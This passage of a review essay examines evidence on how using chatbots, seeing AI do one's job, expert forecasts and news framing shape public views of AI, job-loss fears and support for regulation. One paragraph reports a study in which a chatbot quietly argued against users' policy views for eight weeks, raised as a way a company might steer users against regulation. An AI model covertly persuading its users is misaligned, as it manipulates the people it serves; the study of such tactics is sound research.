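*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found a narrower effect in an experiment run in April 2023, three months before the UK one, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. It compared people who had a short conversation with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and people who did not, with 220 participants in total. Those who chatted feared the chatbot less, enjoyed it more, and formed a more critical and realistic idea of its abilities. They also feared AI in medicine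 less, but their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas did not fall, and their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

The apparent conflict with the UK result may come mainly from the difference in sample size. If Schmidt and colleagues split their 220 participants evenly, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.38 standard deviations. The 10-point fall in the UK experiment is only about 0.2 standard deviations, because the question about humanity split people almost evenly, and they would detect an effect of that size about a third of the time. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a short chat changes feelings about the chatbot, but it could easily have missed a modest effect on views of AI in general.

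The effect of using a chatbot also depends on how people use it. *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants spent three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT, with different groups using it in different ways. Using ChatGPT increased acceptance of AI, and guided exploration without a practical goal increased it most. Guided exploration also encouraged what the researchers call solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all major problems, and with it some uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

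A short chat left people more realistic about a chatbot, while an hour of guided exploration made them more credulous about AI, possibly because people who chat briefly judge the answers on the screen, whereas those exploring with guidance imagine what the system might do next. The guidance itself may also have influenced people, since researchers who lead them through a series of impressive uses are, to some extent, making a case for the technology.

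Acceptance is also different from support for oversight, and of these three experiments, only the UK one asked directly about government limits.

### Optimists adopt first

These experiments randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or to use it in a particular way, but most evidence on chatbots and opinion comes from surveys that compare users with non-users. Users are usually more positive about AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about AI that might one day have experiences of its own, members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI with experiences and less likely to think it dangerous. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, list previous chatbot use among the main factors associated with the direction and intensity of Americans' concern about AI.

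The gap in views between people who use AI and people who don't combines the effect of using it with differences that existed beforehand. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two, so it is not enough to conclude that using AI reassures people.

For *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues asked 5,899 people in central Denmark about AI in healthcare in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024. The average participant was 65, and about half had diabetes. By 2024, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT, though only 155 used it often. In 2022, 62% of these future users already thought that AI's benefits in healthcare outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of those who would not take up ChatGPT. The future non-users were also more than twice as likely to be unsure.

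In 2024, 56% of ChatGPT users and 29% of non-users had positive views, a gap of 26 points. The gap between the same two groups of people had also been 26 points in 2022, and positive views fell by just under 6 points in both groups. A pollster who interviewed them only in 2024 might have credited ChatGPT with the gap.

Isaksen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using ChatGPT improved people's views, based on comparing users with non-users who had given the same answer in 2022. Among people who had been unsure, 29% of those who went on to use ChatGPT had become positive by 2024, against 14% of non-users. Among those who had been positive, 71% of users stayed positive, against 52% of non-users. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the researchers estimated that among people who began unsure, users' odds of becoming positive rather than staying unsure were 3.2 times those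 of non-users.

Both results are arithmetically correct, but they differ because they treat the 2022 answers differently. Suppose a retired engineer who generally likes new technology ticked "don't know" in 2022. He is more likely than other unsure people to try ChatGPT, and also more likely to tick "benefits" next time, whether or not he has tried it. Matching him with another person who ticked "don't know" does not ensure that their underlying attitudes are similar. Comparing the total change in each group avoids that problem, but assumes that enthusiasm would have declined equally in both groups without ChatGPT. If enthusiasts' views would have declined more because they started out more positive, using ChatGPT may have helped to sustain them. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences, such as media reports or experience of other AI tools.

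### Months of use

At work, people who use AI often may be more worried about it to begin with. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, used four waves of a Gallup panel of American employees, from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that technology would eliminate their job within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

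Makridis concludes that using AI raises anxiety about losing one's job. But the people who use AI most at work are often those whose tasks it does well, and a programmer, for example, has reason to worry about that however often she uses it. In the same data, fear is more common in occupations where generative AI can do more of the tasks. Fear also varies with whether an employer has adopted AI. According to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, Gallup found that 18% of US employees thought their job was likely to disappear within five years because of AI or automation, compared with 23% of those whose organisation had adopted AI.

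Makridis has better evidence on managers because he followed the same workers over time, which rules out stable differences between them, such as temperament. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. These gaps could still reflect events that happen together, as when an employer introduces AI, cuts staff and treats people worse in the same year.

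The overall share of workers who thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job stayed at roughly 3–4% in most waves. Meanwhile, *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that frequent AI use rose from under 10% of employees to over 27%. The stable share is only weak evidence that using AI doesn't make workers fear for their jobs, because even if frequent use made people 4 points more likely to hold this view, a 17-point rise in such use would add only about 0.7 points to the national figure.

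Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, also found that fear of being replaced by technology changed little in Finland between 2018 and 2023. But only about 9% of Finnish employees worked with AI themselves in 2023, too few for routine use to have had much effect on the national figure. Statistics Finland had also switched from face-to-face interviews to an online questionnaire, which may have changed how people answered.

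The Gallup results and the UK experiment could both be right. The UK participants used ChatGPT for half an hour on assigned tasks, while Gallup's frequent users see AI doing parts of their own work every week. People can also like a tool and fear it. Fortune (2026) quoted Scott Segal, a social worker in northern Virginia who regularly uses AI to find health services for elderly and vulnerable patients. He believes it could soon replace him and says he is "planning ahead".

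A workplace trial could settle whether months of use cause such fears. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes one with almost the right design. It randomly gave half of 7,137 office workers in several industries Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email, documents and meetings, and lasted six months. But the researchers were studying how people spent their working time, not what they thought about AI.

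The same method would work for beliefs. Workers who received Copilot could ignore it, so comparing those who used it with those who didn't would reintroduce the selection problem. Researchers avoid this by first comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not. Suppose concern about AI fell by 3 points in the group with access, and 60% of that group used Copilot only because they had access. Dividing 3 by 0.6 gives an effect of 5 points among those extra users, if access changed views only through use. Workers without Copilot could still open ChatGPT, so such a trial measures the effect of extra use, an effect that will shrink as chatbots become universal.

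*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomised the topic and whether people typed or spoke, then asked whether they would choose AI or a human in various situations. Emotional support from AI shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen to receive it. So a month of short conversations can change how people want to use AI, which is a separate question from whether they think AI is dangerous or want it regulated.

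### Support for limits on AI as use spreads

The UK experiment provides some evidence that routine chatbot use could weaken support for AI oversight. In the control group, 67% supported limiting some forms of AI, compared with about 58% of ChatGPT users. That is still a majority, and the effect on a whole country would be smaller. If the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 30% to 60%, and each new user's support fell permanently by the 8.3 points seen in the experiment, national support would fall by about 2.5 points. The drop could be close to zero if the effect fades within days. Support could even rise if, as the researchers suspect, more capable AI makes people more worried about their jobs.

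The wording of the question also matters. Participants could read "The government should limit the use of some forms of AI" as proposing a ban on a tool they had just found useful. Someone who objects to that may still want companies to test their systems and accept outside audits. Users in the UK experiment wanted fewer limits on AI but more retraining. If that pattern holds, wider use may increase voters' support for helping displaced workers and reduce their support for restricting AI.

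Concern about AI has risen as its use has spread, which counts against the idea that familiarity will calm the public. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which 73% were anxious about AI, up from 68%. Half of college graduates regularly used AI tools, and graduates were also the group most afraid of losing jobs to AI. In the Danish panel, the share who thought the risks of AI in healthcare outweighed its benefits doubled from 3.3% in 2022 to 6.7% in 2024. It rose slightly more among people who had started using ChatGPT than among those who had not.

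Using chatbots may reassure people even though public concern is rising. An effect of 2 or 3 points would not show up in a national trend if something else was pushing concern up by 5. But any reassurance has been too weak to stop the rise, so officials who want the public to trust AI should not count on wider use to build that trust.

A company could also try to influence its users directly by making its chatbot argue against regulation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a similar tactic on views of economic policy. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of a policy whenever the topic came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved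 opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how using one affects people's views of AI. But it supports Sides's view that effects are smaller in the field than in surveys. The UK participants answered questions about AI right after half an hour of assigned work, so their views may have changed more than those of someone who opens ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

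## What happens when people learn that AI could do their own job

The ChatGPT users in the British experiment were no more afraid for their jobs than the control group, but probably few of them corrected emails or answered law school questions for a living. People might be more alarmed to see AI do the main part of their own work. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig tested this in a preregistered experiment on about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, from 98 occupations that generative AI can affect. Workers in the treatment group watched a video of ChatGPT performing the core task they did most often, but did not use it themselves.

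*What if you see it* (Gallego, 2026), an abstract for an April seminar in Toulouse, reports that the video moved workers in different directions. Those who came to feel more threatened became more supportive of AI regulation, automation taxes, trade protection and codetermination, which gives employees a formal say in how their company is run. They also warmed to what political scientists call "backlash" parties, which campaign against globalisation and the established order. Workers who came to feel more optimistic moved the opposite way on policy. Views changed mainly on new policies aimed at AI, and much less on the traditional welfare state. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, in a 2025 draft of the study, the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.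 The seminar abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is unclear whether a video of one's own work changes people's views more than an op-ed does.

The video alarmed some workers and reassured others, so its average effect could be tiny even if it strongly affected both groups. Suppose it makes 30% of workers feel more threatened, makes 20% feel more optimistic, and doesn't affect the rest. If the threatened workers become 10 percentage points more likely to support an automation tax and the optimistic workers become 10 points less likely, average support rises by only 1 point (3 minus 2). With 3,000 people in each experimental group, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so the experiment would probably fail to detect this effect.

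Estimating the effect on each kind of worker is harder than comparing two randomly formed groups, because each worker either watches the video or doesn't, and researchers cannot observe who became more threatened because of it. Gallego and her colleagues used principal stratification, a statistical method that estimates effects separately for groups defined by how people would respond to the treatment. Random assignment alone does not justify inferring who belongs to which group, so researchers need further assumptions. They might assume, for example, that the video changes policy views only by changing how threatened people feel in their own jobs. That would be wrong if a paralegal who watched ChatGPT draft a contract also learned that AI was more capable than she had thought, and began to worry about everyone else's job.

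The preference for limits over benefits fits poorly with the theory that people support the welfare state as insurance, but it could still be self-interested. Unemployment benefits help only after a job is lost, and they replace only a small part of a well-paid professional's salary. Regulation, a tax on automation or a vote in company decisions might save the job, so a worker who thinks the outcome is still open could reasonably prefer them. The British ChatGPT users, who did not feel threatened, showed the opposite pattern, with more support for training and less for limits on AI.

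### Being told the odds

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 people in the US labour force how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job or fail to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average was 35%, and almost 40% of respondents put the chance above one half. Fear was lowest in education, social services and protective services, where the average was under 25%, and highest in food preparation and transport, where it was nearly 50%. Respondents were probably thinking of driverless lorries and ordering kiosks, since the paper appeared in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, and food preparation and transport don't seem the occupations most exposed to chatbots.

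Golin and Rauh then told some respondents the average answer that people in the same narrow occupation had given to this question in May 2020, and compared it with the respondent's own. A control group received no information. The figure was bad news for people who had guessed lower and good news for people who had guessed higher. Workers learned what their peers feared, which is different from a forecast, and Golin and Rauh do not defend the figures as accurate. They wanted to change workers' beliefs to see what else changed.

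Bad news increased support for redistribution. Among workers who heard a figure 50 to 100 points above their own guess, the preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points and the preferred level of universal basic income more than doubled (a rise of 77 log points). Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union and to place themselves on the political left, and less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election. Good news had weaker effects, though it raised trust in politicians and the wish to vote. Neither kind of news changed workers' plans to retrain or switch occupation, although bad news increased their support for government-funded retraining and good news reduced it.

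These effects are large, but they are for an extreme case, a worker who hears a figure 50 points above her own guess. That can happen only if people in her occupation averaged at least 50%, and even in the most fearful broad occupations the average was slightly lower. Few respondents can have received such bad news, so the typical effect must have been smaller.

The experiment also shows that simply comparing fearful and confident workers would be misleading. In the control group, workers who saw no risk of losing their job to automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who were certain of losing it wanted about a third. If fear alone caused that difference, a 75-point rise in perceived risk should raise the preferred tax rate by about 14 points. News that the risk was 75 points higher than workers had thought raised it by only 4. Part of the gap must be because some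 people did not fully believe the news, but fearful workers probably also favour higher taxes for other reasons, such as low pay.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, ran similar experiments before generative AI arrived. General and job-specific information about automation both changed what American workers believed, but neither detectably changed the policies they wanted. Golin and Rauh describe her 2019 policy results as inconclusive, which is a weaker claim than saying the information had no effect. One possible reason their results differ from hers is that they measured how far the news departed from each worker's own guess. When researchers simply compare people who get information with people who don't, the effects of good and bad news can cancel out, as they would in the video example above.

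Whether information concerns the worker's own job also seems to matter. In a 2022 study by Ladreit, cited by Golin and Rauh, information about the whole economy changed people's view of the overall risk from automation, but not their view of the risk to their own occupation or their policy preferences. However, Zhang's job-specific information had no clear effect on policy views either. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and told some of them how experts assessed ChatGPT. This changed the workers' beliefs but had little further impact.

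Newer experiments personalise the information more closely. *AI Survey France* (Aghion 2026) is the registry entry for an experiment that Aghion and his colleagues ran in April 2026, with a planned sample of about 5,000 people. Half see an infographic that scores their occupation, out of roughly 400, on how far AI can replace the worker, make the worker more productive and make the tasks easier. The other half see nothing. The researchers then ask whether AI is more of a threat or an opportunity for the respondent's job, and about redistribution, regulation and compensation for displaced workers. The entry lists no results. With 2,500 people in each group, the experiment can reliably detect an average difference of about 4 percentage points. But the infographic mixes threatening and encouraging information, so opposite reactions may again cancel out in the average. *The Microfoundations of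 Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from the same month, examines how correcting people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs affects their economic anxiety and the policies they support.

Workers may also respond to the threat at work instead of in politics. *Labor as Capital* surveyed 1,039 employed Americans and showed some of them a short video of AI models talking to customers, doing administrative tasks and drafting presentations. The video explained that companies can train such systems on workplace data. The paper interprets workers' reluctance to share what they know as a response to the threat of AI. Withholding knowledge, like joining a union, is an attempt to keep one's job, and a survey that asked only about taxes and benefits would not detect it.

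### What American workers fear, and what has happened so far

A worker who sees AI doing her job still has to judge whether her employer will cut the job as a result. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Those who used generative AI at work put it at 25%, and those who did not put it at 18%. The researchers asked only users this question until March 2026, so the average for all workers comes only from that month's survey.

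The average is also a poor guide to what the typical worker thought. Nearly half of all workers (53% of non-users and 40% of users) put the chance below 5%. The average reaches 20% because the rest gave much higher numbers. Among non-users, the other 47% must have averaged at least a third.

Some of these percentages are hard to take literally. In 2024, American workers gave themselves on average a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year. That compounds to about 24% over two years, so a 20% risk from AI over the same period would leave only 4 points for every other cause. The 20% is also hard to square with Golin and Rauh's survey, where a 35% risk over ten years is about 4% a year, compared with nearly 11% a year for 20% over two years. Fear may have risen steeply after ChatGPT, or people may give much the same number whatever period they are asked about. Hartley and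 colleagues write that workers' fear of AI slightly exceeds the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes, but the 16% rate they cite is for one year.

Hartley and colleagues tested whether the fears had come true by comparing how job postings and job losses changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations more and less exposed to AI. This difference-in-differences analysis cancels out lasting differences between occupations and nationwide changes. They found no statistically significant effect. Occupations whose tasks predicted 10 percentage points more AI use had 2.7% fewer job postings (standard error 2.7), and their monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment was 0.14 percentage points higher (standard error 0.12).

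Hartley and colleagues say they can rule out anything close to the mass displacement that people fear. This claim is less secure for layoffs. The data are compatible with the monthly rate rising by up to 0.37 percentage points from its normal level of about 1.1%, an increase of a third. If that continued for two years, between 8 and 9 extra workers in 100 would become unemployed at some point. This is well below the average fear of 20% but still substantial, and the gap in exposure between two occupations can be wider than 10 points. The method would also miss any damage that AI did equally to all occupations.

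One of their checks produced a different result. When the researchers measured exposure with a score built largely from observed use of Anthropic's AI, they estimated an 11% fall in job postings for each 10 points of predicted use, significant at the 1% level. They distrust this estimate because companies already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, and the score would then be higher in occupations declining for other reasons. That objection is fair, but a score based on use may also better identify where AI actually does the work.

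*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records and ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, but they responded by reorganising tasks. A video of ChatGPT doing someone's core task can therefore be accurate and still be a poor predictor of whether that person will lose their job.

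This doesn't show that workers are mistaken. The March 2026 respondents were predicting events up to March 2028, whereas the American data on job postings end in February 2025 and the data on job losses end in November 2025. AI systems have become much more capable since then. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether workers are anticipating losses that haven't happened yet or misreading their own experience of AI.

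The data suggest that the fears did not come from visible layoffs in exposed occupations. Fear was higher in those occupations (21% on average, against 16% in less exposed ones), and it rose with use. Among people of similar background in the same broad occupational group, perceived risk was 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours a week of using AI at work. Fear also varied with the type of use. Hartley and colleagues split AI users at the median level of fear and found that 16.9% of the more fearful half used AI for programming, against 12.8% of the less fearful half. The more fearful half were less likely to use it for writing (33.9% against 48.5%).

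Hartley and colleagues think that people learn what AI can replace by using it. Someone who uses it to polish a report sees it speed up her work, but a programmer who watches it write working code sees it do what her employer pays her for. This would also explain why the British experiment did not make people more afraid. Its tasks were probably peripheral to most participants' jobs, whereas Gallego and her colleagues chose the task at the centre of each person's work.

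As in the Gallup data, something other than use may cause the fear. Programmers, for example, may also read more news about layoffs at technology companies. Hartley and colleagues also compared 35 tasks, and the uses most typical of fearful workers include equipment maintenance and speaking, which fit the explanation less well than programming does. The median user's five hours a week with AI are associated with only 1.6 points of extra fear, so hours explain little of the 7-point gap between users and non-users.

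### Worry for workers in general and worry for oneself

Nearly half of American workers see almost no risk to their own job from AI, yet most people expect it to reduce employment. The Pew data on employed Americans showed a similar gap. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024; first published in 2022) found the same pattern in Germany and the United States, where a majority saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

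People can, without contradiction, expect AI to eliminate many jobs but not their own. Someone who expects it to eliminate a fifth of all jobs expects four-fifths to remain, and may have good reason to think hers is among them. The 2026 figures don't suggest that American workers as a group underestimate their own risk either. If their average estimate of 20% were correct, a fifth of the workforce would lose their jobs to AI within two years.

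People's worries about their own jobs and about the economy also seem to have different sources. A nurse or an electrician knows a good deal about why a machine would struggle to replace her, but learns about accountants' prospects from the news. General information about AI should then change her view of the economy but not of her own job, as happened in Ladreit's study. A demonstration of AI doing her own work could change both.

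An experiment by Battiston and colleagues shows that greater worry about jobs in general can be enough to change people's policy views, even if they don't become more worried about their own job. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group of 3,304 people, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Another 2,650 people read a statement by a fictitious politician who predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In this group, the share wanting intervention was 6.7 percentage points higher, and the share giving job losses as a reason was 12.1 points higher. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five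 years.

That result counts against the idea that opinion on AI mainly follows self-interest, at least in the short run. The difference in policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later. Self-interest also makes it hard to explain why nearly two-thirds of adults wanted government to act, when fewer felt personally at risk. Many must be thinking of other people or of the country.

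AI can also hurt people without taking their jobs. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which 51% of American workers said that AI's benefits would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, while 6% thought that workers would be the main beneficiaries. Employees who are sure of keeping their jobs may still expect lower pay, closer monitoring or a heavier workload. Parents may worry about their children's prospects, which is neither purely selfish nor purely about society. Surveys that ask only about job loss miss these concerns, so they probably understate the role of self-interest.

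Feeling personally threatened by AI does appear to affect which policies people want. Golin and Rauh's respondents wanted more redistribution after bad news about their own occupation, while in the study by Gallego and her colleagues, workers alarmed by ChatGPT's performance wanted more regulation. The difference may reflect when each survey took place and whom it covered. Golin and Rauh surveyed the whole labour force at a time when low-paid workers felt most at risk, and such workers have more to gain from a basic income. Gallego and her colleagues studied only occupations exposed to generative AI, many of them skilled and better paid.

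If AI takes over more of people's core tasks, more workers will see for themselves what the video showed. The results from Germany, Italy and the United States suggest that this will divide workers, since some will feel threatened and want limits on AI while others will feel helped and oppose limits. A union that campaigned on the risk to its own members' jobs could end up arguing with members whose work had become easier. Campaigning on the risk to jobs in general could also appeal to the many people who feel safe in their own.

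## Whether expert forecasts and news reports move people

In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang, who had run the earlier experiments on information about automation, tested whether an expert forecast has more effect when the predicted date is close. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. All three forecasts described AI and robots replacing a wide range of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses.

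Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with nearer dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or public money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading any forecast raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

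UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which does not match the abstract. It also reports that people who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, though not by a meaningful amount, and that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

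The sample was large enough to rule out big effects but not small ones. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Even with the three forecast groups combined, a 5-point rise in support for a policy, about what Coppock finds after an op-ed, would have reached statistical significance a little over half the time. Many people in the control group had probably also seen similar predictions in the news, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

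### Why the nearer dates had no extra effect

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal*. According to the theory, people picture a distant event through a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence, and a near one through concrete, incidental details. A teacher who hears that AI will replace teachers in 2060 might think about technology and progress, but if the date is 2026, she might think about her own classroom and mortgage. Psychologists and campaigners often infer that a nearer threat will feel more real, so people will worry more and want the government to act. Choi (2023) had found some support for the first step, since people who read that AI's effects were near saw more risk in AI than people who read that they were distant.

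The theory does not strictly predict that near threats are more frightening, however. Trope and Liberman argue that people give more weight to an event's abstract features when it is distant. If the essence of the forecast is that machines will replace people, a date of 2060 could make that idea more prominent, while a date of 2026 brings to mind practical obstacles, such as broken equipment in schools. That would make the 2060 result less strange. But Menon and Zhang changed only the date, so every group read about the same occupations in the same terms. Changing the date may do little to change how vividly people imagine losing their jobs.

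Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found a forecast of 2060 more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. In March 2024, the 2026 forecast meant that AI would be able to replace nurses and software engineers in less than three years. A reader who thinks technology experts would announce a revolution whether or not one was coming should, by Bayes' rule, not change her mind when they announce one. The small change in expected dates fits this explanation. If readers had accepted the forecasts, the 2026 group should have expected automation much sooner than the 2060 group.

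The 2060 result could also be due to chance. If all three forecasts truly raised worry by the same small amount, 0.1 standard deviations, each would reach significance about 42% of the time, and exactly one of the three would do so in roughly a quarter of experiments like this one. Showing that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast requires comparing those two groups directly, because one significant and one insignificant result may come from nearly identical estimates.

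Menon and Zhang did not test how much people believed the forecasts, so disbelief remains a plausible guess. It better explains why the date made no difference than why policy views stayed the same. People who read a forecast became more concerned about unemployment, so they cannot have dismissed it entirely, yet they wanted no more retraining or income support than the control group.

### Reassuring findings and opposite conclusions

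Believable information can also leave average policy views unchanged. In February and March 2019, Arntz and colleagues surveyed 3,066 Americans and 2,081 Germans aged 18 to 55 who were working or looking for work. The survey was done well before ChatGPT, and its questions covered digital technology and automation in general. One group read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make companies more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited a study of industrial robots in 17 advanced economies that found no significant fall in overall employment. A second group read that skilled workers had displaced less skilled ones, and a control group read nothing.

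The first message reduced concern about overall unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. For comparison, left-wing Americans were about 0.2 standard deviations more concerned than right-wing Americans with similar jobs and backgrounds. The message did not significantly reduce people's fear for their own jobs. The second message had very little effect, probably because around 90% of people already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

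The message did not significantly change average support for any of four kinds of policy: redistribution, help for the poor, unemployment support, and measures such as training. Nor did it change how much of a possible $1,000 lottery prize people chose to give to charity. Disbelief cannot explain much of this lack of effect. Of the people who rated the information, 87% found it trustworthy and 82% found it helpful. It came with a full reference to a published study and described what had already happened, which is easier to accept than a prediction. The sample was also large enough to detect an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations 97% of the time.

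This average combined opposite reactions. Arntz and colleagues had asked participants beforehand whether technological progress would raise or lower the value of human work. Optimists, who expected that value to rise, wanted less government help after reading the reassuring message. People who expected little change wanted somewhat more help, and pessimists did not change their policy views.

The message reduced fear of unemployment among pessimists but not among optimists, yet only the optimists wanted less government help as a result. This suggests that fear of unemployment was not what made people want help. The message did make optimists keener on digitalisation and less concerned about skilled workers, so they may have seen less for government to do.

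Arntz and colleagues speculate that reassurance can make a problem seem less in need of government help, but also more solvable. For example, a machinist who thinks automation will wipe out factory work may regard retraining as a waste of money, but consider it worth paying for if he learns that employment has held up. Among people with neutral views, the message may also have drawn attention to inequality, although that change was not statistically significant.

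These subgroup results are less certain than the average. Far more people expected the value of human work to fall than to rise, and Arntz and colleagues estimated each group's response separately because the sample was too small to establish differences between groups reliably. They contacted the American participants again four weeks later, and 2,225 answered. People who had read the reassuring message had not gone back to their earlier views, but something else seems to have influenced the control group in the meantime, so the follow-up does not show whether the effect lasted.

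A government could not reuse this message today without changes, because the study it cited concerned robots in factories, and Arntz and colleagues note that the effects of newer AI were still largely unknown. If employment falls in occupations exposed to AI, people who remember the message may be harder to reassure again.

### News articles about benefits and risks

Forecasts and research findings usually reach people through news reports, and journalists choose what those reports emphasise. Researchers call this choice framing. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested one-sentence frames. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no frame, 59% after a sentence about solving the world's problems and 55% after one that mentioned the end of humanity.

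A later experiment, published in Science Communication in 2025, used texts closer to real news articles. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel matched to the census. One group read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits for health, jobs, public safety and education. Another read a 405-word article about possible harms in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write and spending more time with devices than with teachers. The control group read only a short definition of AI.

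Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on benefits raised the average by 0.40 points and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80. Ratings of whether the benefits outweigh the risks rose by 0.24 after the article on benefits and fell by 0.67 after the article on risks. The article on risks also made people think it more important for the federal government to regulate AI, by 0.21 points on another 7-point scale. It strengthened agreement that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI, and reduced trust in science to solve problems without creating new ones. The article on benefits did not significantly reduce support for regulation.

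The control group is a weak comparison because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the 400-word article. This removed hasty people from the two article groups but not from the control group, which had no article to read. If patient readers favour regulation more than hasty ones do, the filter would exaggerate the negative article's effect on support for regulation and hide any fall caused by the positive one. The filter matters less for the gap between the two article groups, because both went through it. Their ratings of AI's effects ended up 1.2 points apart, a fifth of the length of the scale, so the slant of a news report can change what people expect from AI, at least for a few minutes.

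Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found much the same pattern on a narrower topic. Their preregistered experiment in 2025 included 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI can save energy, others read one about how much energy it consumes, and a control group read neither. The table compares the two experiments and gives each change as a percentage of the length of the scale. The first experiment measured beliefs about AI's effect on daily life, and the second measured beliefs about its effect on the environment.

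| Text | Change in belief that AI's effect is positive | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mock news article on AI's benefits, 2024 | +6.7 | Not significant |
| Mock news article on AI's risks, 2024 | −13.3 | +3.5 |
| AI saves energy (Brodeur and colleagues) | +10.3 | −2.1 (not significant) |
| AI consumes energy (Brodeur and colleagues) | −14.7 | +2.7 |

In both experiments, bad news changed beliefs more than good news did, and support for regulation changed at most a quarter as much as beliefs did. The last figure in the table is statistically significant only because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the direction they had predicted. It would fall just short of significance in a conventional two-sided test.

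Margalit and Raviv found the reverse, with positive comments having more effect than negative ones. But their workers were judging algorithms for specific tasks, and the positive comments gave reasons why an algorithm might do such tasks well. The mock articles described AI in general, including robots and surveillance, so the negative one may have had more effect because it contained more frightening material. In a German experiment with 862 people, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, a news-style article that emphasised progress raised trust in AI modestly. A handful of texts is too few to show whether good or bad news about AI generally has the stronger effect.

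None of these experiments showed people both positive and negative articles, as a newspaper reader would see over a few weeks. Reading both might leave opinions roughly where they started, or the negative articles might have a larger effect.

### How far the public still is from the experts

If forecasts spread easily from experts to the public, the two groups' expectations should converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their expectations using a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Every month, the institute surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public.

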